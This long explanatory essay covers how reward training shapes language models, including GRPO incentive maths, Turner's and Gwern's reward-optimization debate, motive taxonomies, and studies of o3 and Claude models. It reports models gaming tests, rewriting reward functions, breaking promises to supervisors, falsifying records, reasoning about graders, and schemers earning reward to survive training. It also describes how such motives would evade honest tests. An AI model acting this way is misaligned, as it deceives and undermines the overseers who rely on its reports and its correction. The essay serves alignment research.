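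They explain the result by separating two incentives that a loss function creates, one to learn more from the image and one to choose the best report given what the network has learned. The 99-to-1 weights give the right incentive for choosing a report. The report that minimises the weighted loss is about 92 percent for a patient whose true chance of pneumonia is 10 percent, and 99 percent for a patient whose true chance is 50 percent. But these reports are so close that the network gains little by learning to tell such patients apart. If only pneumonia cases counted, the best report would always be 100 percent, and the network would have no incentive to learn anything.

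Autor and colleagues note that the incentive is stronger when the probabilities are already extreme, so the weights don't weaken learning everywhere and might help where early learning is very easy. They also stress that they describe the network only as if it formed a belief and then chose a report.

They observe that multiplying all the weights by the same number would not restore the incentive to learn, because in practice engineers would offset it with a lower learning rate. The problem comes from the shape of the loss function, meaning how the loss changes as the predictions improve. An economist can summarise the strength of a contract with linear pay in one number, α. For a network, the learning rate may cancel out that number, and two loss functions that favour the same final decisions can still lead it to learn different things.

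### How long a rare behaviour takes to become common

The formula for the gradient also shows how fast a reward works. Suppose that one behaviour earns Δ more than another, and that p is the probability of the better one. The better reward is (1 − p)Δ above the average and the worse reward is pΔ below it. The logit of the better behaviour therefore rises at the rate p(1 − p)Δ, and the other falls at the same rate. Their difference is the logarithm of the odds, which grows at the rate

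2p(1 − p)Δ

This is fastest at even odds and almost zero when either behaviour is very rare. If the better behaviour starts with a small probability ε, the time it needs to reach even odds is

[1/ε − 1/(1 − ε) + 2 ln((1 − ε)/ε)] / (2Δ)

or about 1/(2εΔ). One unit of time is one update with a learning rate of 1, or 100 updates with a learning rate of 0.01. With Δ = 1, a behaviour that starts at 1 percent needs about 54 units, and a behaviour that starts at one in a million needs about 500,000. The reward is the same in both cases.

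Other training rules are much less sensitive to the starting point. The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of its parameters. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) explains that, in a simple softmax policy, following it amounts to adding each option's value directly to its logit. The log-odds then grow at the constant rate Δ, so the time to even odds is about ln(1/ε)/Δ.

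Bay and Yearick's formula gives an intermediate result for GRPO. The table applies it to the same two behaviours, assuming the groups are large enough that sampling noise does not matter.

| Starting probability | Plain gradient | GRPO with very large groups | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 54 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1,000 | 13.8 |

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes GRPO's average update, in the limit of small steps, as a natural-gradient flow. Such a flow can be slow for rare behaviour, depending on the quantity it increases, so this description doesn't by itself show that the last column applies in practice.

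Real groups are also much too small for the middle column to hold for a one-in-a-million behaviour. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers to each question. A behaviour with a probability of 1 percent appears at least once in 47 percent of such groups, while a one-in-a-million behaviour appears in about one group in 15,600. With groups of that size, reaching even odds takes about 63,000 units by the same formula, instead of 1,000.

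A third behaviour can make the wait longer. Mei and colleagues gave three options rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and started the policy with a 94 percent chance of choosing the worst. When the best option started at 5 percent and the second best at 1 percent, the policy came close to the best option within about 100 updates. When they swapped those two starting probabilities, it took more than 7,000. After the swap, the second-best option at first gained more than four times as fast as the best one, because the policy sampled it five times as often. It soon dominated, and the best option was then rarely sampled and earned only slightly more than the policy's usual choice.

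In both cases training eventually settles on the best option, as the argument for "maximal" implies. But a difference of four percentage points at the start changed the training time by a factor of about 70. Tasks with many steps can take far longer to learn. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a task in which the best action at an early step keeps losing probability until the policy has learned a later step, so its probability then has further to rise.

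Changing the training rule can shorten these waits without changing the reward. The method in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives less weight to pushes from rare actions that do worse than average. Mei and Osband study a limiting case with separate logits, where the policy starts nearly certain of a wrong choice and the best option has a fair share of the remaining probability. They prove an upper bound on the escape time that grows with the logarithm of the starting odds against the best option. The bound is also larger when the wrong choice starts closer to certainty, when the reward gap is smaller or when there are more options. They give a counterexample for policies whose parameters affect several situations at once, as a language model's do, though the method still helped a small network of that kind.

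### What the reward does not push on

A behaviour that the trainer never samples gets no direct reinforcement, however well it would have scored. Its probability may still change, because a network doesn't have a separate logit for each behaviour. The same parameters affect many answers, so making one behaviour more probable also makes similar ones more probable. Whether this effect reaches an unsampled behaviour depends on whether the network already treats it as similar to the reinforced one.

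The reward also doesn't directly favour either of two behaviours that score the same, such as real sorting and stored answers. Barzdukas and colleagues show that under the natural gradient the ratio between two such behaviours never changes. The ratio of real sorting to stored answers starts at 29 to 1, so by the time buggy programs have fallen to 1 percent, about 96 percent of programs really sort and 3.3 percent print stored answers.

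Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, under the plain gradient, the more likely of two equally good behaviours increases its lead. In this example, stored answers rise slightly at first, to about 1.1 percent, then fall to about 0.2 percent by the time buggy programs are down to 1 percent. This favours honest programs only because they were more common at the start. If the starting probabilities were reversed, the same reward and rule would nearly eliminate real sorting.

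When GRPO scores only the finished answer, it gives the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in that answer. A successful program's comments and variable names are therefore reinforced as much as the line that made it work. If these features have nothing to do with success, the updates affecting them cancel over many samples. But if the model's careful programs also tend to have long comments, long comments become more common too, even though no test checked for them.

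The training rule can favour some answers over others even when their rewards are equal. The original GRPO divides each answer's update by the answer's length. As *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out, this reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer, so training favours long wrong answers over short ones. In the paper's experiment with a small model, removing both this division and the division by the standard deviation made wrong answers substantially shorter. Both versions used the same reward, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

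*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes another such effect. Words like "wait", "however" and "perhaps" often begin a new line of reasoning. Standard GRPO training gradually removed these words from places where the model had used them with low probability, and performance stopped improving and then collapsed. Huang and colleagues attribute this to excessive penalties on the words when they occurred in failed answers. A rule that protected them allowed training to continue for 3,000 steps. Even within the update itself, then, the reward is not the only thing that shapes the network.

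### The reward against the starting point

Developers can weaken a reward by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In the basic form of this objective, if a behaviour has a reward advantage of Δ, a penalty with weight κ limits the change in its odds to a factor of e^(Δ/κ), however long training lasts. With Δ = 1 and κ = 0.25, a behaviour that starts at 1 percent settles at about 36 percent. The size of the reward matters again because the reward competes with the penalty, as a bonus competes with a manager's preferences. DeepSeekMath's developers used such a penalty, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that developers can drop it when a program checks the answers.

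Without a penalty, a reward's influence on a behaviour depends on how far training has shifted the behaviour's log-odds and where they started. A probability of 1 percent corresponds to log-odds of −4.6, and one in a million to −13.8. If training adds 7 to both, the first behaviour ends at about 92 percent and the second at about 1 in 900. A single reward share λ for the whole system would miss this difference. The training also does not directly change the relative probabilities of behaviours that earn the same reward.

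## Whether a trained system comes to want its reward

An incentive works through the worker's expectation of it, so an unannounced bonus can't make anyone work harder. Selection can improve results without that expectation. If a firm secretly records each salesperson's results and dismisses the weakest every month, average sales will tend to rise even though nobody has changed how they work. Policy-gradient training is a kind of selection, because it works whether or not the network represents the score.

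Selection can still produce someone who responds to incentives. The firm might end up with people who love selling, people with good territories, or people who have guessed what it records and care only about that. It could not tell from its sales figures which kind it had. Researchers disagree about how often reward training produces the equivalent of the last group.

### Turner's argument

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward would probably not be the main aim of a system trained on it. Many people expected the opposite, some because textbooks define reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward. The strict definition of a reward optimizer, a system that reliably picks reward over the task, comes from this essay. A system could meet that definition without explicitly representing reward.

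In Turner's main example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press updates the robot's network, strengthening the computations about trash, bins and arm movements that led to the act. Turner suggests calling the reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid implying pleasure.

Suppose the robot later learns how the button works. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. If it now aims at clean rooms, it may even have a reason to leave the button alone, because it can foresee that pressing it would lead it to keep pressing buttons and let the trash pile up. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason.

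Turner also answers an argument for expecting trained systems to optimize for reward. The argument relies on theorems that certain learning methods eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that if these theorems applied to people, everyone would eventually seek out a very rewarding drug, even one on the other side of the world. The theorems assume that the learner keeps trying every action, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. A network that never tries tampering with its reward gets no direct reinforcement for tampering.

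The other argument is that training selects for high reward and so must produce systems that want it. Turner points out that evolution selected for the spread of genes and produced people who mostly want other things. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it. If a system earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours seeking reward, the goal or red things.

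Turner did not claim that reward optimizers are impossible. The essay allows that intelligent systems may care about reward as a weaker, secondary aim, and that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because such thoughts help both with solving mazes and with writing sonnets. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the post to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of learning a model of the world and planning with it. The original essay also says that Turner had not yet analysed the case where the network is a pretrained language model.

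### Gwern's objections

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied that the thesis fails even for model-free methods, because such a method can train a network that itself plans for reward. Gwern's example is a choice between two levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other 0. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever because it gives the higher reward. If the trainer stops the updates and swaps the rewards, the network keeps pulling left, so it fits Turner's description.

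Gwern then considers a network that has a memory and receives the history of its payouts as input. The training method is the same, and the payouts switch from time to time during training. After training, the network's parameters are fixed, but when the payouts switch, it pulls the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then changes to the other one. It has learned to estimate which lever currently pays and to act on the estimate. It therefore behaves as if it had a plan for getting reward, although the training method contains no such plan.

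The example shows that a system trained with a model-free method does not necessarily ignore reward. It does not show that the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because getting the payout is the whole task and the network never has to choose between the two. The network also receives its past rewards as input, which language models usually do not. But a language model can often infer from a task what a grader will check, which may serve the same purpose.

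Gwern also objected that Turner's restriction leaves out the systems that matter, including humans and language models. The restriction does exclude systems that plan with an explicit search, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero. It less clearly excludes language models, since GRPO and similar methods used to train them are policy-gradient methods. A stronger reason to doubt that the 2022 argument covers language models is that pretraining has already taught them what rewards and graders are.

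### Turner's reply

By 2025, language models were often cheating on programming tests, and people asked Turner whether this had refuted the thesis. Turner replied in December 2025 that the term "reward hacking" covers both specification gaming, such as hardcoding the answers to tests, and reward optimization, in which a model would go after the reward number itself, for example by overwriting the function that computes it. Turner considered nearly all the observed cases to be specification gaming, which the 2022 essay was not about.

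Turner cited an experiment that Anthropic published in 2024 as evidence on the other kind. Anthropic trained Claude on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then gave it access to its own reward function. Claude modified the function in 8 of 33,000 trials by Turner's count, whereas a reward optimizer would have done so nearly every time.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) views the same experiment with more concern. It describes the result as a weak positive sign, because some models rewrote their reward function without ever having been trained to do so. Neither retraining on honest behaviour nor training to be harmless eliminated the tampering. The review adds that the series of gameable tasks was artificial. The low rate of tampering is strong evidence against a settled desire for reward in those models, but weaker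 evidence about later models, which have had much more reward training.

Turner now considers direct reward optimization more likely than in 2022, though still not the default outcome, for two reasons. First, Turner had assumed that a system would form its aims before it knew anything about reward, as a child comes to love friends long before hearing of dopamine. Language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so they may produce some thoughts about it from the start, which training can strengthen. Second, language models are also trained on many stories in which clever AIs pursue reward, and may come to act like those AIs.

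Turner stated what result would prove this prediction wrong. A published study would have to show a system, trained by reinforcement learning, that meets three conditions:

- When it has a clear choice between more reward without the task and the task without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks.
- The behaviour came from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so.
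- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

A second, harder prediction is that such behaviour comes from imitating misbehaving AIs. It would fail if the same result appeared in a model that had not been trained on text about AI, or if other credible evidence ruled out imitation as the cause.

The third condition makes the test narrower than the 2022 definition. A model that deliberately gave users wrong answers because a faulty grader preferred them would be choosing reward over the task, but it might never touch the reward signal. Turner's prediction could then prove correct even if models cared a great deal about their graders.

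### Several motives can earn the same reward

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Mallen and Shlegeris give a way to compare the possible motives. They treat a network's behaviour as the combined result of many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. They call a pattern a motivation if it favours actions that it predicts will bring about some result. They use the model to predict behaviour and do not claim that a network contains separate parts for beliefs and desires.

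Mallen and Shlegeris judge how well an aim would do by drawing a diagram of causes. In the sorting example, writing a program that sorts correctly makes the tests pass, which leads to a reward, which gives the patterns behind the program more influence when people later use the model. One can place a possible aim anywhere on this diagram and ask whether a system that pursued it competently would also end up with more influence. They find three kinds of aim that can gain as much influence as possible.

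Reward-seekers aim at the reward, which in this diagram is the only thing that determines their influence. Schemers aim at something that their influence would help bring about. A schemer that wants as many paperclips as possible in the distant future needs to survive training, so it earns rewards for now. The third kind is a mixture of narrower drives that together produce the best-scoring behaviour. A coding model might want tests to pass when there are tests, want to please a human reader when there is one, and have a fixed habit of closing its brackets.

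The developer's intended motive usually scores lower than all three if the reward has flaws. If a test's stored answer is wrong, a model that wants to sort lists properly would lose points that a model that wants to pass tests would get. Mallen and Shlegeris think intended motives may survive anyway, because real training stops well before behaviour is optimal.

Several motives can earn the top score, so the score can't determine which one emerges, just as it couldn't determine whether training produced real sorting or stored answers. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the problem to Bayesian reasoning, in which the final probability of a hypothesis depends on its prior as well as on the evidence. They use "prior" broadly, to mean everything that affects which motive emerges other than rewarded behaviour.

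These considerations conflict. A single aim such as reward is simple and applies everywhere, which might favour reward-seekers and schemers over a collection of narrow drives. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways to want reward, which favours schemers. But a schemer has to work out each time that earning reward serves its goal, and training might remove this extra step because the step never changes what the model does. Narrow drives are faster still, since they require no reasoning about training. Pretraining favours motives that are common in human writing, and many current models finish reward training without finding cheats that would have earned reward.

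Nobody has measured the relative strength of these effects, so the model organises the arguments but doesn't predict a particular motive. Mallen and Shlegeris also acknowledge that the order of events in training may matter. If a system happens to be punished early for a clumsy cheat, it may never try the subtle version that would have worked, and a diagram of a single round of training would not show this.

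### Relatives of the reward-seeker

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) extends the first kind. If training can produce a system that wants reward, it could as easily produce one that wants an immediate cause or effect of reward. The essay calls all these systems fitness-seekers.

One member cares about the return on its current action instead of the reward for the whole episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow an action, usually with later ones counting for less:

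Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a system earns 5 at the first step, 0 at the second and 1 at the third, and γ is 0.9. The returns are 5.81, 0.9 and 1. A system that cared only about return would ignore the 5 by the time it reached the second step. If there is a single reward at the end and γ is 1, as is common for language models, every action has the same return and the two motives lead to the same behaviour.

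Another member of the family, the influence-seeker, wants to keep its influence over what the deployed model does and will give up reward to keep it. Developers could try to distinguish it from a reward-seeker with what the essay calls an honest test, in which they truthfully offer the system full control over its reward in a sealed environment and watch what it does. The table shows what a capable system with each motive would do if it believed the offer.

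| Motive | During training | In an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | Earns top reward | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| Influence after training | Earns top reward | Declines, so that developers will deploy it |
| Long-term goal (schemer) | Earns top reward | Usually declines, for the same reason |
| Mixture of narrow drives | Earns top reward | Depends on the drives |

A system that declines the offer might therefore be an influence-seeker, a schemer or exactly what its developers wanted. A reward-seeker might also not believe the offer, because developers could interrupt it and train the behaviour away. Redwood Research warns that repeated training against such tests could replace reward-seekers, which are fairly easy to notice, with influence-seekers or schemers, which are harder to notice. According to the essay, these are idealised cases and real systems will probably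 be less clear-cut.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A toy model from March 2026 tries to say when reward-seeking should spread. On each task, a system reasons about its reward with probability p. It then succeeds with probability s, compared with probability l when it relies on skills that are specific to the task. Its average reward is ps + (1 − p)l. If training follows the gradient of this average, and each of the three probabilities has its own logit, the push toward reward-seeking is

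p(1 − p)(s − l)

and the push toward better task-specific skill is

(1 − p) × l(1 − l)

With p = 0.01, s = 0.6 and l = 0.3, the first is about 0.003 and the second about 0.21. So on a single task, the system learns it long before it learns to think about rewards, and by then thinking about them no longer gives an advantage. This supports Turner's expectation.

The result can change when there are many tasks. Suppose reward-seeking learned on one task carries over fully to all the others, while task-specific skill doesn't carry over at all. With 100 tasks, the push toward reward-seeking is then 100 times as large as with one, about 0.30, and exceeds the push toward each skill. If s stays at 0.6, it takes about 125 tasks or more for reward-seeking to reach even odds before the task skills catch up. If p starts at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, it takes about 1,220. In the full model s also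 improves, but simulations with up to 10,000 tasks show the same pattern: the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks it needs to overtake the task skills.

The model's conclusion depends on the assumption that reward-seeking carries over between tasks more easily than other skills do. Arithmetic and careful reading also help on many tasks and have nothing to do with reward, and if they carry over as easily, reward-seeking loses its advantage. The model also ignores any drawback of thinking about graders. Its author warns against taking the details seriously and proposes measuring these quantities in small language models first. The model still shows how broad pretraining and a broad set of tasks could together overcome the obstacle that Turner described, because pretraining makes p greater than zero and the variety of tasks multiplies the push toward reward-seeking.

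### Models that reason about their graders

Researchers have since looked for this tendency in real training runs. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied the company's reasoning model o3 at several points in its reward training, before any safety training. They searched its written reasoning for what they call metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the story of the task, much as a tabletop game player might use knowledge their character lacks.

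During training, metagaming increased on tests of both alignment and engineering skill. The share of alignment tests in which o3 remarked that it was in an alignment test rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent, though its training had included no tasks of that kind. Metagaming also rose on a task where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. The model also searched more often for a grader among the files it could open.

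But its conduct did not consistently worsen along with its reasoning. On a task where o3 could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers, the rate of misaligned actions rose and fell with no significant net change. Successful reward hacking during training remained very rare. Later alignment training had mixed effects. On a task that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the large drop in metagaming meant that the model's reasons had changed or that it had stopped writing them down. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. On a test where a high score would block the model's release, both metagaming and misaligned actions became more common. In ordinary use, metagaming appeared in about 0.03 percent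 of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

A model's written reasoning is poor evidence of its motives. As Turner notes, a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may want reward, may want something reward would help it get, may be copying how AIs talk in stories, or may just mean it wants to do well.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader and observed whether its behaviour followed, rather than relying on what models write. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one way of writing a Python list and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then wrote programs. If each copy used the style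 its grader rewarded, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

Højmark and colleagues made the parties' preferences conflict because a simpler version of the method had failed. When the documents described only one party's preference, models guessed that the others agreed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. To check the improved method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The results mostly matched the party each model was trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks the user-pleasing model measured as leaning slightly toward the grader.

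They then applied it to four stages of o3's reward training, again without safety training. As training went on, the model sided more and more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law. Its behaviour changed much less when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, so it is unlikely that later versions had simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

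In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of o3's reward training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed its grader wanted, while the early version's honesty depended on this much less. The documents may have made honesty more prominent, since both beliefs lowered the early version's rate of broken promises well below its starting level. That could affect the numbers but would not easily explain why the gap between the columns grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

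This is the best evidence so far that reward training can make a model care about its grader's judgment, and it counts against a strong reading of Turner's thesis. But it doesn't meet Turner's conditions for being wrong. The late version broke its promise to finish the task, so it never had to choose between the task and the reward, and it didn't interfere with the reward signal. A hand-picked transcript comes closer to meeting those conditions. A user asked for an odd number, visible data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and a late version of o3 answered 4. Højmark and colleagues also define reward-seeking by its effect on behaviour, so their method can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a way to protect another goal.

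Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where it wrote nothing about one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader lowered the model's training reward and changed its behaviour, mostly in style and presentation.

Newer models are also more sensitive to signs of a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The figure doesn't show whether that awareness made the choices better or worse. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small and tentative experiment in which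 Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a rigged task 34 percent of the time, and 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. A model that wanted a good score would cheat less after reading that sentence, but so would one that took it as a hint about what people wanted.

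High reward alone is even weaker evidence that a system wants its reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), some models' reward was the grade they gave themselves. Their reward rose almost to the maximum while their accuracy stayed low. When the reward came from an outside check, it still tracked accuracy. Selection is enough to explain the self-graders' behavior, even though they look as if they crave reward. Answers that happened to come with a generous grade earned more reward, so training made generous grades more common. It would have done so even in a model with no interest in grades.

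### Indifference to reward is not a flat wage

Even if Turner is right and the system isn't working for its reward, it doesn't follow that the reward is like a flat wage. It would follow for an employee, because a commission only motivates someone who wants the money. A salesperson who did not care about money would sell the same amount on commission as on salary.

The inference fails for a network, as Gwern's simple lever-puller shows. Suppose it began by pulling each lever half the time. A constant reward would not have systematically changed this. When the left lever paid 1 and the right paid 0, it came to pull left every time, and it kept doing so after the payouts switched. It is completely indifferent to reward, yet its entire preference for the left lever came from reward. Turner's claim that reward carves patterns of thought into a network likewise implies that reward shapes the network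 a great deal.

A system can also pursue a score that has not shaped it. For example, a pretrained model might alter its grades while continuing a story about an ambitious student, even though those grades had no role in its training. We therefore can't use evidence about a system's motives to determine how much of its behaviour the reward has produced.

Motives can still affect what a reward does, because training can strengthen only what the model tries. A model that thinks about its grader may look for a flaw in the tests and find a cheat within a few attempts, while a model that dislikes cheating may never produce one for training to reinforce. A model that understands its own training could also choose its answers with the coming update in mind. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that a Chinese model occasionally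 reasons this way without prompting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discusses Anthropic's account of a training episode in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered how its answer would affect its own later values. An employee can refuse a bonus but can't use it to decide what they will want next year, whereas a model that reasoned this way well enough could influence how its rewards change it.

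## What pretraining supplies before any reward is given

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a flat wage works only if the worker will do something useful that nobody pays for. Employees get that willingness from their upbringing, their friends and their earlier jobs. A pretrained model has learned to predict what people with those experiences write, though it has had none of them itself. Whether a reward is maximally high-powered for the model depends partly on whether this learning gives it anything like an employee's motives.

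### How a model learns characters from text

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that by predicting a great many texts in pretraining, a model learns to simulate real people, fictional characters and AI systems. They call these simulated characters personas. To continue a story well, the model has to predict what the people in it will do. In their example, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A good continuation requires some representation of what each of them knows and wants.

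A developer can turn a pretrained model into a crude assistant by showing it a dialogue between a user and an AI and letting it write the AI's part. On their account, post-training refines this one character, which they call the Assistant. It becomes more knowledgeable and helpful but is still a character, like David. Its goals and values are the character's rather than the network's, much as Macbeth's ambition is not Shakespeare's.

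Marks and colleagues also use this account to predict that training on an answer to a prompt makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. In the sorting example, a reward for printing stored answers would make that trick more common and might also make the Assistant more like a programmer who cheats. They offer the same explanation for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault such as insecure code makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations.

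### Evidence from behaviour and from inside the network

Some of what AI assistants do seems to come from the human writing they were trained on. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 has described running code on a MacBook Pro that it did not have. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon and seemed to make worse decisions when it did, so a reward for playing well would have discouraged the panic.

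In another case, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with half a sentence about not revealing a secret goal. The model completed it with a plan to hide that it wanted to make paperclips, a standard goal in stories about AI takeover. The model probably drew this goal from pretraining, since it is implausible that anything in post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips. The completion is only weak evidence of what Claude wants, because the half-sentence already implied a secret goal and the model filled in a familiar one.

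Researchers have also looked inside the networks, which represent text as long lists of numbers called activations. Some directions in these numbers correspond to traits. For example, one direction is active when a model reads sarcastic people, and adding it to the Assistant's activations makes the Assistant sarcastic. Marks and colleagues also cite work that found an "Assistant Axis", a direction that separates assistant-like characters from others. It already exists in pretrained models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters.

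Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested how early such directions form. They used OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published copies from many points in its training. At each point, they compared the model's activations when it wrote about a character who was evil, flattering, rude or humorous with its activations when it wrote about a character without that trait. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, although the one for humour barely emerged.

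Directions from early in pretraining still changed the finished assistant's behaviour after supervised training, preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Preference training did the most to suppress evil and flattery, and reinforcement learning suppressed them little further. The directions changed during pretraining, since the earliest had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, where 1 means identical.

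So the reward training in OLMo-3 did not have to build its representations of character from nothing. But a model can represent cruelty without being disposed to be cruel, because a kind character also needs to recognise cruelty. Rewards could leave these representations in place and still change how often the model acts on them.

### Awkward evidence and the limits of the account

Assistants also do things no ordinary character would. Models with advanced mathematical skills have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 once worked out that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Some near-gibberish strings can make a model comply with harmful requests, though nobody would expect them to persuade a person.

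Marks and colleagues attribute these failures to the network's limits as an author. A character in a story may claim that water boils at 50°C because the author doesn't know the real boiling point. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic errors, but it makes their account hard to refute, because one can blame almost any inhuman behaviour on poor simulation.

The coin-flip experiment is harder to explain as text prediction alone. Researchers wrote a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails. They stopped just before the result and let the model continue the message. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variations it consistently favoured the result that led to the preferred task, while the pretrained model typically gave each result about an even chance. A network that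 only predicted text would have no reason to favour the Assistant's preferences when writing the user's words.

Comparisons of models before and after post-training have also found a few new internal features, under 1 percent in one study. The true share could be higher. Marks and colleagues point out that the evidence may be biased toward their own view, because inherited features may be easier to interpret.

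It is unclear how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. At one extreme, the network is a neutral simulator, like a computer's operating system, and every aim belongs to some character. At the other, the network has alien aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. Between these extremes, post-training might build a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to answer as Alice on most subjects and as Bob on the Olympics, which would mislead users even though neither character lies.

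This possibility complicates the comparison with an employee. A reward could control the system's behaviour by determining when each character learned in pretraining appears, without changing the characters themselves.

A network can learn goal-directed behaviour without inheriting a character from pretraining. Networks that started from random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from rewards alone. Marks and colleagues still expect language models to reuse characters, because adapting an existing one is easier than building something new. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones to many uses. Their argument is strongest for tasks that a human character could plausibly do, such as answering questions in conversation.

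### Changing what a model reads about AI

If an assistant draws its character from text, changing the text should change the assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this on four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text, filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. These documents described AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving badly for the other.

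Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The remaining 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

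| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40 to 6 percent is the most informative result, because the model could not have memorised those answers from the documents. The harmful documents had a much smaller effect, and none on the textbook questions. Stories of good behaviour also worked better than not mentioning AI, perhaps because many showed an AI considering a bad action and rejecting it.

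All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time on the questions with matching documents, and the model that had read about well-behaved AIs did so 9 percent of the time. The documents had shifted the choices by about 2.1 in log-odds, while post-training and the prompt together shifted the ordinary-text model's choices by about 0.5.

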